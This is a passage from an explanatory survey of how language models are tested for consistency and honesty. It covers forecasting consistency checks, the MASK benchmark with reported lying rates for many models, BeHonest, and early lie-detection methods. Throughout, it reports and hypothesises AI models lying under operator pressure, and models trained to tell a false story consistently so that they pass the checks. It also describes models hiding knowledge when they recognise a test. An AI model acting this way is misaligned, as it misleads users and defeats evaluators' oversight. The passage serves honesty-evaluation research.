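GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3.5-turbo except on Bayes' rule. The Bayes' rule check, in the bottom row, uses a stricter standard than the others because the researchers took the square root of the difference before applying the threshold of 0.2. Suppose a model puts $P(A)$, $P(B)$ and $P(B \mid A)$ at 50% and $P(A \mid B)$ at 40%. The products $P(B \mid A)P(A)$ and $P(A \mid B)P(B)$ are 0.25 and 0.20, and the square root of their difference is about 0.22. This counts as a strong violation even though changing one number by 10 points would fix it, while a 10-point error on the negation check wouldn't count.

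Fluri and colleagues asked the identical question four times and found that randomness accounted for less than a fifth of the strong violations. When they told GPT-4 to work out the opposite question before answering, its negation violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but its rewording violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. Getting a model to pass one check may therefore not help it pass the others.

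The third area was law, where even experts disagree about the right decision. Fluri and colleagues took the records of 1,560 criminal suspects and wrote ten altered versions of each, all clearly better or clearly worse than the original. They then asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether each suspect should get bail. In 78 cases (5%), the model refused a suspect bail but granted it when the same suspect had a worse record. We can tell that the model made a mistake in these cases without knowing the right bail decision.

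They also tested an older type of language model that predicts whether a case involves a human rights violation. Rewording a randomly chosen fact rarely changed its prediction. Rewording the fact the model weighted most heavily reversed half of its "no violation" predictions, but only 7% of its "violation" predictions. As in chess, a targeted search found problems that random testing mostly missed.

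### The main kinds of relation

Novikova and colleagues list several logical relations that researchers have tested, including negation, symmetry and transitivity. Forecasting tests also use rules from probability theory, and other tests compare a model's output with its own judgment of that output. The table applies each kind of check to the untested drug. The last column describes a model that would pass the check while knowing nothing about drugs.

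| Relation | Rule | Example | A model that passes without knowing anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | The probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1 | If the trial has a 40% chance of success, it has a 60% chance of not succeeding | Says 50% to everything |
| Symmetry | Exchanging two items that play the same role changes nothing | "Does the drug interact with warfarin?" and "Does warfarin interact with the drug?" | Gives every question the same answer |
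| Transitivity | If A requires B and B requires C, then A requires C | Approval requires a trial and a trial requires volunteers, so approval requires volunteers | Says that everything requires everything else |
| Conjunction | Two events together are no more likely than either alone | "Succeeds and wins approval" gets at most the probability of "succeeds" | Says 50% to everything |
| Conditional probability | $P(A)P(B \mid A) = P(A \text{ and } B)$ | With a 40% chance of success and a 75% chance of approval after success, both together have a 30% chance | Says 100% to everything |
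| Producing and judging | A model accepts that its own output meets the request | It lists the drug's side effects, then confirms that each one is a side effect | Says yes to everything |

The problem in the last column has occurred in practice. *Accurate, yet inconsistent?* (Jang, Kwon and Lukasiewicz, 2021) tested symmetry by swapping two labelled sentences. One small model, asked whether pairs of sentences meant the same thing, answered "equivalent" every time. This made it 100% consistent, but it was right on 68.4% of the pairs.

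A larger model in the same study had the opposite problem. It was right 90.0% of the time when judging whether a sentence labelled "Premise" implied one labelled "Hypothesis". But when the sentences swapped places but kept their labels, it gave the same answer only 64.3% of the time. People were right 77.3% of the time and gave the same answer 96.0% of the time. The comparison is a little unfair to the model, because Jang and colleagues trained it only on sentences in the original order.

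Passing many kinds of consistency check at once is much harder than passing one. A model that assigns 100% probability to every statement satisfies the conditional probability rule but fails the negation check. A model could still pass every check by answering all questions as if some imaginary world were real, and comparing its answers with each other can't rule this out. Its answers would be like the detective novel in the isolation objection, which is consistent but not true.

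A model that lies consistently can pass for the same reason. Fluri and colleagues suggest that consistency tests might help detect dishonest answers, assuming it is easier to be consistent when telling the truth. They don't test that assumption. Comparing a model's answers with and without pressure to lie is a more direct approach.

### Measuring a contradiction by what a trader could win

A model that gives an event a 48% chance in one run and 50% in the next contradicts itself but may still be a good forecaster, so an evaluator needs to measure how serious a contradiction is. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measures this as the amount of money someone could make by betting against the contradictory forecasts.

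Suppose a model gives an event a probability of 0.6 and its negation 0.5. As with the rain tickets, a trader can make a Dutch book by selling the model both bets for a total of 1.10, paying out 1 whichever bet wins, and keeping 0.10.

If prices never changed, the trader could repeat this forever and make unlimited profit. Paleka and colleagues therefore imagine a market where trading moves the price. A trader who moves an event's price from $p_0$ to $p$ receives $\ln(p/p_0)$ if the event happens and $\ln\frac{1-p}{1-p_0}$ if it doesn't. A negative amount is a loss. The inconsistency score is the largest profit the trader can guarantee.

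In the example, the best strategy is to move the event's price from 0.6 to about 0.55 and the negation's price from 0.5 to about 0.45, so that the two prices add up to 1.

| | Gain on the event | Gain on the negation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The event happens | −0.086 | +0.096 | 0.010 |
| The event doesn't happen | +0.117 | −0.106 | 0.010 |

In general, if the model gives the event probability $a$ and its negation probability $b$, the guaranteed profit is

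$$V = -2\ln\left(\sqrt{a(1-b)} + \sqrt{(1-a)b}\right).$$

This measure treats contradictions near certainty as more serious. If a model gives an event a probability of 0.89 and its negation 0.01, the sum is also 0.10 away from 1, but the score is 0.057, more than five times as high. The higher score seems right, because the first answer implies odds of about 8 to 1 for the event, while the second implies odds of 99 to 1.

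The measure also puts different kinds of checks on one scale, so an evaluator can add their scores. Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed when its score reaches 0.01, roughly the score of the 0.6 and 0.5 example. By that standard, OpenAI's o1-mini failed the negation check on more than half of its question pairs.

### Do consistent forecasters make better forecasts?

Paleka and colleagues tested eight models from 2024, with and without written reasoning. They used 242 questions from two forecasting websites and 1,000 that a model had written from news articles. All the events were settled after the models' training data ended, so the researchers knew the outcomes but the models shouldn't have. GPT-4o wrote related questions for ten kinds of logical check.

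They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster that always says 50% scores 0.25. The table gives the correlation across forecasters between inconsistency and the Brier score. A high positive number means less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate. Besides the betting measure, the researchers used a statistical measure, which compares each violation with the random variation expected from a forecaster that estimates probabilities by simulation.

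| Check | Website questions, betting | Website questions, statistical | News questions, betting | News questions, statistical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Conditional probability, three events | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| $P(A \text{ or } B) = P(A) + P(B \text{ and not } A)$ | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Conjunction | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
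| Rewording | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Negation | 0.60 | 0.67 | −0.36 | −0.13 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.66 |

Conditional probability checks had the highest correlation with accuracy in three of the four columns. On the news questions, forecasters that did better on the negation check tended to be less accurate.

Weaker forecasters may tend to stay near 50%, which would explain this difference. The model that says 50% to everything passes seven of the ten checks, including negation, rewording and conjunction, and fails only the three in the top rows of the table. On conditional probability, for example, it fails because 0.5 times 0.5 is 0.25 rather than 0.5, and its betting score is about 0.07. Forecasters that stay near 50% would therefore do badly on these three checks but not on the negation check. Paleka and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

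The correlations are imprecise. With twelve independent forecasters, an observed correlation of 0.6 would have a 95% interval from about 0.04 to 0.87, and forecasters that use the same model with different prompts aren't independent. Paleka and colleagues also left out forecasters with Brier scores worse than 0.25 and warn that the trends may not hold for future models. Part of the correlation may arise because more capable models are both more consistent and more accurate at forecasting. But general ability doesn't seem to be a better guide to forecasting accuracy, since the same forecasters' error rates on MMLU had correlations of only 0.55 and 0.38 with their Brier scores.

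Paleka and colleagues built a system that asks GPT-4o-mini a question and a related one, then adjusts the answers until they are consistent. The resulting forecasts were more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but not reliably on other checks, and they were not reliably more accurate. Consistency may be a useful sign of accuracy among models that haven't been adjusted this way, but an evaluator can't assume that it remains one after a developer has optimised for it.

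### When more consistent models make more mistakes

Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, found a link in the opposite direction. They studied whether a model's judgement of its own work agrees with what it was trying to produce. This matters because developers increasingly have models review their own work, as when a programming assistant checks a code change it wrote.

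Each test has two steps. In one test, the model first rewrites a multiple-choice question so that every original option is wrong and a new option, "None of the above", is right, and then answers the rewritten question. Mancoridis and Hitzig ran 12 such tests on ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, covering 491 concepts from medicine, finance and other fields. In the table, a score of 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, so agreement 46% of the time on a yes-or-no question, where chance is 50%, scores −0.08.

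| What the model has to write | The question it then answers about its own text | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| A valid example of a concept | Is this a valid example? | 0.89 |
| An invalid example of a concept | Is this an invalid example? | 0.67 |
| A right answer with correct reasoning | Are the answer and the reasoning both correct? | 0.66 |
| A right answer with wrong reasoning | Is the answer right and the reasoning wrong? | 0.58 |
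| A right answer with incomplete reasoning | Is the answer right and the reasoning incomplete? | −0.08 |

They then compared consistency with a set of 215 medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. In one, a patient with heart disease describes chest tightness and wonders whether it is anxiety. The model replies that the symptoms are very consistent with anxiety and mentions emergency care only in case they get worse. The physicians judged that it should have given urgent safety instructions.

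For each model and each of 49 medical concepts, Mancoridis and Hitzig calculated the share of mistakes that the model reproduced. They had 440 combinations of model and concept to analyse. An appendix says that they dropped Gemini 3 Pro from this part, which would leave nine models. If $v$ is the expected share of mistakes reproduced, $a$ is accuracy on medical examination questions and $c$ is consistency, their statistical model is

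$$\ln\frac{v}{1-v} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 a + \beta_2 c .$$

They estimated $\beta_2$ at 1.116, so more consistent models reproduced more of the mistakes even after controlling for medical knowledge. An increase of 0.2 in consistency would raise the expected share of mistakes reproduced from 50% to about 56%. They call this combination of useful consistency and greater vulnerability the "consistency dilemma".

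The evidence for it is fairly weak. The p-value is below one in a million if we account only for similarity among results about the same concept, but it rises to 0.036 if we also account for similarity among results from the same model (two-way clustering). With only about nine models, even this correction may be too small. Leaving out the test with incomplete reasoning reduces the estimate to 0.617 and raises the p-value to 0.236.

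The effect also disappears within a single model. When Mancoridis and Hitzig gave each model its own baseline to compare concepts within the same model, the coefficient fell to 0.147 (p = 0.66). A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose one model has a consistency of 0.8 and reproduces 60% of the mistakes on every medical concept, while another has a consistency of 0.5 and reproduces 40%. The more consistent model makes more mistakes, but we can't use either model's consistency on chest pain or epilepsy to predict which concept it will get wrong, so the cause would have to be something about each model as a whole.

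A habit of saying yes could raise both a model's consistency and its number of mistakes. "Yes" is the consistent reply in ten of the 12 tests, including all five in the table, so a model that always said yes would score perfectly on those ten. The same habit might lead it to accept a patient's suggestion that chest tightness is only anxiety. But if the habit affected every subject equally, it would not make consistency and mistakes rise and fall together across concepts.

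This explanation is untested, and Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they haven't fully separated consistency from a tendency to agree. The models don't say yes to everything, since they said no slightly more than half the time when asked whether their incomplete reasoning was incomplete. But some models may say yes more readily than others.

Mancoridis and Hitzig compare the incomplete-reasoning test with medical mistakes in which the model leaves out an urgent warning. They give a model credit for admitting that its reasoning is incomplete. We would expect a model that notices such gaps to leave out fewer warnings, yet this test strengthened the link between consistency and mistakes. A habit of saying yes would explain that, though with nine models it could also be chance. Researchers could check by rewording half of the judging questions so that "no" is the consistent reply.

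Measurement noise may also hide a real effect within models. Each consistency score for a model and concept averages at most 12 yes-or-no tests, so the scores are noisy, and this kind of noise tends to push a coefficient towards zero. The 95% interval for the within-model coefficient runs from about −0.5 to 0.8, so a moderate effect in either direction is possible.

The forecasting and medical results don't contradict each other, because the two studies measured different kinds of consistency. But both rely on comparisons of a small number of whole models, so neither shows which of a single model's answers to trust. To find out, an evaluator would have to use anchor questions to check whether the model's contradictory answers are wrong more often than its other answers.

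### False alarms

A contradiction proves an error only if the questions are related as intended, and the people or models who write them can make mistakes. Paleka and colleagues had a model reject flawed sets of questions, such as those with a supposed negation whose detailed conditions weren't the opposite of the original's. They also scored how relevant the events were to each other, to avoid odd combinations such as SpaceX's value given a rise in Sri Lanka's rice harvest. Fluri and colleagues checked their rewordings by hand but say they may have missed some that could describe a different event.

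Even a rule that looks certain can have exceptions. One monotonicity check assumes that the men's 100 metres world record can never get slower. But it did in 1989, when athletics officials removed Ben Johnson's record after he admitted taking steroids.

Ambiguous questions cause a similar problem. "Will the drug work?" could mean that it lowers blood pressure or that it prevents heart attacks. A model that says yes to one wording and no to another may have interpreted them differently, and both answers may be right. Forecasting questions with detailed conditions reduce this problem, but the conditions must match across related questions.

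A change of context can make a different answer correct. Novikova and colleagues point out that apparent inconsistency may reflect a model's ability to adapt to different users' needs. For example, a model might recommend a drug to one patient but advise a pregnant patient against it. The evaluator should therefore change only the part of the prompt being tested.

A model may also have a good reason to change its answer. If it searches the web between two questions and finds a new trial, its later forecast should differ from the earlier one. Similarly, a chess engine can search slightly further ahead after making its recommended move, so its score may change a little even if it has made no mistake. Fluri and colleagues don't count these small differences as failures. When testing a model that can search the web, the evaluator can give it the same documents for every question.

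Forecasts that influence events are harder to test for contradictions. If a trusted model predicts that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and make it fail. If it predicts that the bank will survive, they may leave their money there and the bank may survive. Either forecast would come true, so two copies of the model could disagree without either being wrong. Fluri and colleagues say their method doesn't yet handle such cases.

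False alarms matter more as models improve. Suppose 40 of 1,000 question pairs are badly built and all produce apparent contradictions. A weak model that contradicts itself on 30% of the other 960 pairs adds 288 real contradictions, so about 12% of the total are false alarms. A strong model that contradicts itself on 2% of them adds only 19, so about two thirds are false alarms. An evaluator who compared the raw counts would still rank the two models correctly, but would make the strong one look about three times as inconsistent as it is. Someone therefore needs to read the apparent contradictions before counting them, and a strong model may produce few enough to read them all.

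## Comparing what a model says with and without pressure to lie

A model that always tells the same lie can pass every test for contradiction. Because a liar usually has a reason to lie, an evaluator can also compare the model's answers with and without that reason, keeping the facts the same. Suppose a model says in a neutral conversation that a drug probably won't work, and then writes to investors that it almost certainly will. The evaluator has good grounds to suspect a lie, even without knowing whether the drug works.

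Ren and colleagues turned this idea into MASK (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge), a set of 1,500 scenarios that give a model an incentive to say something false. They published 1,000 scenarios and kept 500 private to check whether developers had fitted their models to the public ones.

### One scenario from start to finish

Each scenario has a proposition with one blank, which takes either one of two options or a number. Scale Labs' *MASK*, a page that ranks models on the private scenarios, explains the method using the question of whether the San Diego Zoo has living woolly mammoths. The rest of this example is invented.

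The test starts with the pressure prompt. In the system prompt (the model's standing instructions), the operator tells the model to answer enquiries for a travel company that promises a living mammoth on its best-selling zoo tour. A customer asks whether the mammoth is real, and the model answers once.

The evaluator then opens new conversations that don't mention the travel company and asks the mammoth question three times. If the three answers agree, the evaluator asks two related questions, such as whether the species is extinct and whether a visitor to the zoo could photograph a living mammoth. If those answers are consistent with the first three, MASK treats the repeated answer as the model's belief. If any answer conflicts with the others, MASK records that the model has no belief about the matter. For numerical propositions, such as the American poverty rate in 2020, the evaluator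 skips the related questions.

Another language model, the judge, reads each response and fills the gap in the proposition. It leaves the gap empty if the response is non-committal, as in "some people say there are mammoths". Ordinary software then measures honesty by comparing the statement made under pressure with the belief, and accuracy by comparing the belief with the true answer.

| Reply to the customer | Neutral answers | Honesty | Accuracy |
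|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, it's real" | No three times, related answers fit | Lie | Accurate |
| "No, it's a life-size model" | No three times, related answers fit | Honest | Accurate |
| "You'll have to come and see!" | No three times, related answers fit | Evasive, not a lie | Accurate |
| "Yes, it's real" | No, yes, no | No belief, not a lie | No belief |
| "Yes, it's real" | No three times, but a visitor could photograph one | No belief, not a lie | No belief |
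| "Yes, it's real" | Yes three times, related answers fit | Honest | Inaccurate |
| "No, it's a life-size model" | Yes three times, related answers fit | Lie | Inaccurate |

The last row is Pablo Ibbieta's case, a lie that happens to be true.

The honesty score is $1 - P(\text{lie})$, where $P(\text{lie})$ is the share of scenarios in which the model lies. Evasive answers and missing beliefs therefore raise the score. For MASK, Ren and colleagues chose scenarios in which a false answer could plausibly mislead a user or another audience, instead of checking whether the model intends to deceive anyone.

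Some scenarios pressure the model to continue a draft that contains falsehoods, make up statistics, write disinformation or stand by a false claim it made earlier. In others, the system prompt gives the model private facts and encourages it to tell the user something different. These make up 27% of the private set. For them, MASK uses no neutral questions and assumes that the model believes the facts in the prompt.

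### The first results

Ren and colleagues tested 30 widely used models. The table gives results for five of them as percentages of scenarios. The column for ten attempts counts a scenario if the model lied at least once when given the same pressure prompt ten times.

| Model | Honest | Evasive or no belief | Lie | Lie in ten attempts | Accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6 | 25.8 | 26.6 | 42.1 | 82.2 |
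| GPT-4o | 21.8 | 33.7 | 44.5 | 63.0 | 78.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20.7 | 30.9 | 48.4 | 64.0 | 79.4 |
| Grok 2 | 14.2 | 22.8 | 63.0 | 71.2 | 72.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9 | 73.0 | 13.1 | 35.8 | 23.0 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash were about equally accurate, but Gemini lied nearly twice as often, a difference that a test of knowledge would not have shown.

The bottom row shows that a model can get a high honesty score without often giving honest answers. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, lied least of all the models tested, so it has the highest honesty score, 86.9%. But it gave a clearly honest answer in only 13.9% of scenarios, and in most of the others it either evaded the question or had no belief to contradict. If we count only the scenarios where a model was clearly honest or clearly lied, Llama was honest in 51% of them and Claude in 64%.

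The lying rates don't measure how often these models lie in ordinary use. According to Scale Labs, the scenario writers tried their scenarios on seven models, including GPT-4o mini and an early Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Ren and colleagues then kept only the scenarios that had drawn a dishonest response. This makes the test sensitive, but it may also make those seven models look worse than models the writers didn't use.

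The automatic judge also makes mistakes. When Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, their verdicts on lying matched the judge's 86.4% of the time.

### Larger models know more and lie no less

Across 27 models, Ren and colleagues found that the amount of computing used in training had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with the honesty score. Models trained with more computing were much more accurate, but they also tended to lie more.

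Part of the second correlation arises because small models have fewer beliefs to contradict. When Ren and colleagues left out the scenarios in which a model had no belief, the correlation was weaker but still negative. When they also required a model to avoid lying in all ten attempts, the correlation disappeared. The results are therefore good evidence that scale alone doesn't make models honest, but much weaker evidence that it makes them dishonest.

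The Qwen 2.5 models show the pattern within one family. Between the smallest (0.5 billion parameters) and the largest (72 billion), accuracy rose from 21% to 66% and the lying rate from 15% to 49%. Clearly honest answers also rose, from 16% to 23%, because the larger model evaded the question or lacked a belief less often.

Models' preferences may partly explain why some lie more than others. Ren and colleagues asked models to choose between outcomes, some honest, such as returning a lost wallet with the cash inside, and some dishonest, such as falsifying a financial report. Models that more strongly preferred the honest outcomes tended to lie less on MASK, with a correlation of about −0.5 across all scenarios.

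### Two attempts to reduce lying

Ren and colleagues tried two ways to make models more honest. The simpler one adds a system prompt instruction to be honest and truthful. The other, called LoRRA, compares the model's internal activity under honest and dishonest instructions, then trains a small set of extra weights to push the activity towards the honest pattern.

| Change in honesty score, percentage points | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
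|---|---|---|
| Instruction to be honest | +12.2 | +8.8 |
| LoRRA | +6.6 | +13.1 |

Neither method eliminated lying. The honesty score also rises when a model becomes evasive, so some of the improvement may come from evasiveness. Both models were small and already old when the study came out, and without any intervention they lied in less than a quarter of scenarios. The same methods may not work as well on a model like Grok 2.

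### Scores for newer models

Developers now report MASK results in system cards, the documents that describe how they tested a model before release. Mashable's *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026) gives Anthropic's figures for five Claude models. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) uses a modified version of MASK. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* and *Grok 4.6 Model Card* use another version, MASK-Rectified, which doesn't count a response as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role.

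| Model | Honesty score | Version of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.4% | MASK |
| Claude Mythos | 95.4% | MASK |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | MASK |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.3% | MASK |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.1% | MASK |
| Grok 4 | 57% | Modified by xAI |
| Grok 4.20 | 73% | Modified by xAI |
| Grok 4.5 | 99.3% | MASK-Rectified |
| Grok 4.6 | 98.1% | MASK-Rectified |

The Claude scores are far above the 73.4% that Claude 3.7 Sonnet got in the original study, but small differences among the scores are harder to interpret. If a judge is wrong about one response in seven, as the original study's judge seems to have been, its errors could be more common than the lies of a model that scores 95%. Developers may use better judges now, but they would have to recheck the judge's accuracy on models that rarely lie.

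xAI changed both the model and the grading between Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.5, so we can't conclude that Grok became almost perfectly honest. To separate the two effects, xAI would have to publish one model's score under both sets of grading rules.

xAI suggests that Grok 4.20 lied less than Grok 4 because it was better at following instructions. This is a puzzling explanation, since in MASK the pressure to lie often comes from the instructions. The same system card blames better instruction-following for Grok 4.20's greater willingness to cooperate when a system prompt encourages misuse. Training for honesty is another possible cause. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) had already reported that such training reduced deception. If the training scenarios resemble MASK's, though, a better score may not carry over to other situations.

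Scale Labs' ranking avoids some of these problems because it uses private scenarios and the same procedure for every model. Scores range from about 42% to 96%. Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning shares first place at 95.3%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental scores 55.9% and Llama 4 Maverick 49.7%. Between 25% and 35% of responses are evasive or come from models with no belief, so even a model near the top may be clearly honest in only 60 to 70% of scenarios.

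Reasoning before answering doesn't always help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on the ranking rises from 72.3% to 82.1% when it reasons first, but o3-mini's falls from 49.7% at low reasoning effort to 46.8% at high effort.

For most models in both the ranking and the original study, the two scores are within about three points of each other. Llama 3.1 405B is an exception, with 61.4% in the ranking and 72.0% in the study. The ranking and the study use different sets of scenarios, but such a large gap for only one model suggests that something else also differed, perhaps how the evaluators ran the model.

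A MASK score can influence whether a company releases a model. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* says xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model, with a dishonesty rate of 71.9%, although the company's framework set a limit of 50%. xAI argued that the result wasn't a serious concern because it didn't expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. This seems a poor defence, because programmers also need a coding model to report honestly what it did and whether its code passed the tests.

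### Meta's Code World Model

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) has the most detailed MASK results for a single newer model. Code World Model (CWM) has 32 billion parameters and is designed to write and reason about programs. Meta ran it on the 1,000 public scenarios and reported a normalised honesty score, which leaves out scenarios where the model has no consistent belief:

$$\text{normalised honesty} = 1 - \frac{P(\text{lie})}{P(\text{belief})}.$$

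When the judge saw only CWM's final answers, the model lied in 47.4% of all scenarios, which gives an ordinary honesty score of 52.6%. The two published scores imply that it had a consistent belief in about 86% of scenarios. Dividing 0.474 by 0.86 gives a lie rate of about 55% in those scenarios, or a normalised honesty score of about 45%.

| Model | Honesty | Normalised honesty |
|---|---|---|
| CWM, final answer only | 52.6% | 44.8% |
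| CWM, reasoning also visible | 62.7% | 55.5% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 52.0% | 48.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 53.5% | 49.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.7% | 87.3% |

CWM scored higher when the judge could also read its reasoning, because the reasoning sometimes contained admissions that were missing from the answer. A user who sees only the answer doesn't benefit from those admissions.

Meta then read CWM's reasoning to find out why it lied. In about a fifth of the cases analysed, the model never mentioned that the request conflicted with what it knew, and it lied in roughly three quarters of those. CWM lied in 61% of all the cases analysed, which implies that it also lied in about 57% of the cases where it did mention the conflict. Noticing the conflict may make lying less likely, but it clearly doesn't prevent it.

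Meta addressed this with a new system prompt that instructs the model to describe the request, check whether it conflicts with the model's knowledge, discuss any conflict or uncertainty, and explain its decision before answering. With this prompt, normalised honesty on final answers rose from 44.8% to 56.8%.

Meta's closer analysis of 387 scenarios helps determine whether CWM became more honest or just more evasive.

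| System prompt | Honest | Evasive | Lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92 | 58 | 237 |
| Structured | 147 | 67 | 173 |

The model told 64 fewer lies, gave 55 more honest answers and evaded only 9 more times, so most of the improvement was in honesty as MASK defines it. It still lied in 45% of these scenarios.

The improvement may come from the new prompt's order to always state its true knowledge rather than from the reasoning steps. Ren and colleagues' plain instruction to be honest raised Llama 2's ordinary honesty score by 9 to 12 points, and Meta's longer prompt raised CWM's by 12. Meta could test whether the steps help by comparing its prompt with one that contains only the order. Meta also doesn't know whether the new prompt makes CWM worse at other tasks.

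### Is inconsistency dishonest?

MASK uses consistency to find out whether a model has a belief. *BeHonest* (Chern, Hu and colleagues, 2024) treats consistency as part of honesty itself, along with recognizing what one knows and avoiding deceit. The benchmark tests nine models in ten scenarios, four of them about consistency. One changes only the layout of a question, such as its spacing or capital letters, and measures how much accuracy varies. Another shows the model worked examples in which the right option is always A, to see whether that biases its answers. A third asks the model whether its own answer is reasonable, and the fourth challenges its answer by suggesting a random wrong one.

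The objection to this approach is that an inconsistent model may be unsure rather than dishonest. Suppose a model names Sugeno as the 2010 award winner, then names Hopfield when the same question is in capitals. MASK would record no belief and therefore no lie, which would make the model look more honest, while BeHonest would count the change against it.

Chern and colleagues have a point, because users who get a confident "Sugeno" don't know that different formatting would have produced "Hopfield". But the fault is in hiding the uncertainty, which another part of BeHonest measures more directly by asking questions nobody can answer. GPT-4o declined to answer only 31% of them, while the much smaller Mistral 7B declined 50%.

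A model that changes its answer after a challenge is harder to judge. It may still believe its first answer and be trying to please the user, or it may have been unsure and taken the challenge as a hint. To find out which, the evaluator could use essentially MASK's method and ask the original question several times in new conversations. If the model returns to its first answer every time, it probably gave in without changing its mind.

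BeHonest's overall consistency score can't serve as an absolute measure of a model's consistency, let alone its honesty. Chern and colleagues rescale each result according to the best and worst of the models tested, so adding a new model could change the scores of all the others.

### When the pressure prompt changes the belief

To judge whether a model lied, MASK assumes that the model still believes its neutral answer when it replies to the pressure prompt. Suppose the travel company's instructions said that scientists had just cloned a mammoth and given it to the zoo. The model might believe them and tell the customer that the mammoth was real. MASK would count this as a lie because the model gave a different answer in the neutral conversations, which didn't mention the clone.

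Ren and colleagues tried to prevent this by excluding prompts that claimed new evidence and, where possible, setting scenarios in years covered by the models' training data. Scale Labs says about 65% of the collected scenarios remained after filtering for this and other faults.

After each of GPT-4o's replies to a pressure prompt, they also asked a follow-up question designed to remove the pressure and check whether the model thought its statement was true. If the model had changed its mind, it should have defended the statement. Excluding evasive replies, GPT-4o's reports of whether it had lied matched MASK's verdicts 83.6% of the time.

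We can use this figure to estimate how many supposed lies might have been sincere. Lies made up about two thirds of GPT-4o's clearly honest or dishonest replies. Even if every disagreement was a supposed lie that GPT-4o defended, those would be only about a quarter of its lies. In some of them, the model was probably still playing the character in the system prompt. A change of belief therefore seems unlikely to explain most of GPT-4o's lies, unless the follow-up question pushed the model to confess.

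### When the model is playing a part

A model may treat a prompt that pressures it to lie as a role to play, and an actor speaking his lines isn't lying. BeHonest has this problem when it gives a model the role of werewolf in a game of Werewolf and counts concealing that role as lying. All the players expect the werewolf to bluff, so it is hard to call the concealment dishonest.

Ren and colleagues excluded obvious fiction and silly examples, and avoided placeholder names such as "ABC Company", which might suggest to the model that nobody would be deceived. But Scale Labs says that about half of the disinformation scenarios, and 15 to 25% of the other kinds, include a direct request for the model to take a position that contradicts its beliefs. If a user asks for a false press release and the model writes it, the model hasn't deceived the user.

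GPT-4o's admissions don't settle this, because an actor will also admit afterwards that his lines were false. Ren and colleagues reply that the output could deceive other people, such as the readers of the press release. That is a good reason to count such cases when testing whether a model will help spread falsehoods. But these cases are much weaker evidence about whether it will deceive the person it is talking to, so evaluators who care about that should report the direct requests separately.

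xAI's correction for role-play has the opposite weakness. A model could show in its reasoning that it was only playing a part, then produce a press release with no sign of this. If the grader excused the response because of the reasoning, the readers would still be deceived.

### When the model lies in both conditions

The most serious objection is that a model may also lie when nobody seems to be pressing it. For example, a company might train a model to promote its mammoth tours in every conversation. The model knows that mammoths are extinct, but it tells both customers and evaluators that the zoo has a living one. If its answers to related questions fit the story, MASK will classify it as honest but mistaken.

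This model believes in the mammoth under the working definition of belief. The definition makes the test possible but doesn't answer the objection. Ren and colleagues also found that larger models passed the belief consistency checks more often, and took this as support for treating models as having beliefs. But models would also pass more often if they had become better at telling a false story consistently.

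The accuracy results provide a better defence. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's beliefs were accurate in 82.2% of scenarios, so it gave false neutral answers in at most about 18%, and ignorance probably explains many of those. Lying under neutral questioning doesn't seem to be common for the kind of public facts that MASK uses.

This is less reassuring for questions on which a model might have a motive of its own, such as whether it cheated on a task or deliberately failed a test. Removing the travel company's instructions takes away the pressure the evaluator added but leaves any motive the model acquired in training. A model that recognises the neutral questions as part of a test may also have a reason to repeat a false answer.

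An evaluator can make consistent lying harder by varying the neutral condition. The evaluator might reward a correct answer in one conversation, make clear in another that an honest admission will have no bad consequences, and ask in a third for a practical decision that depends on the fact. If the model calls a drug safe in all of them but consistently recommends a different one for hypothetical patients, there is reason to doubt that it believes what it says. Anchor questions about similar drugs could help too. If a model gets nearly all of them right but repeatedly gets one company's drugs wrong, it may be hiding what it knows, though it may also have learned from biased sources. To measure how well these checks work, researchers need models whose hidden beliefs they already know, such as models they have trained to lie.

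## Testing the tests on models known to lie

To find out how many lies a lie detector catches, researchers need to test it on statements they know are lies. That means knowing what the model believed and that it said something else. An answer key isn't enough, because it doesn't show whether the model believed its wrong answers.

### Lies on request

The easiest way to get known lies is to instruct a model to lie. In *How to Catch an AI Liar*, Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023) did this with questions that the model answered correctly when asked plainly. After each statement, they asked 48 fixed, unrelated yes-or-no questions, resetting the conversation after each question. Some questions were about lying, some were factual, and some were nonsense, such as whether "swift idea quakes" are green. A simple statistical model then used the 48 answers to estimate the probability that the statement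 was a lie.

The method relies on a model behaving differently after it has lied, and needs neither the true answer nor access to the model's internals. Pacchiardi and colleagues trained it only on lies that GPT-3.5 was instructed to tell, but it also detected lies by other models, including some that they had trained to lie and some that lied without being told to while playing a salesperson. They didn't fully understand why it worked so widely. Lies that a model picks up as a side effect of reinforcement learning, in which developers reward it for good results, matter more to an evaluator because nobody asked for them, but the researchers didn't test the method on these.

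### Building a model that lies without instructions

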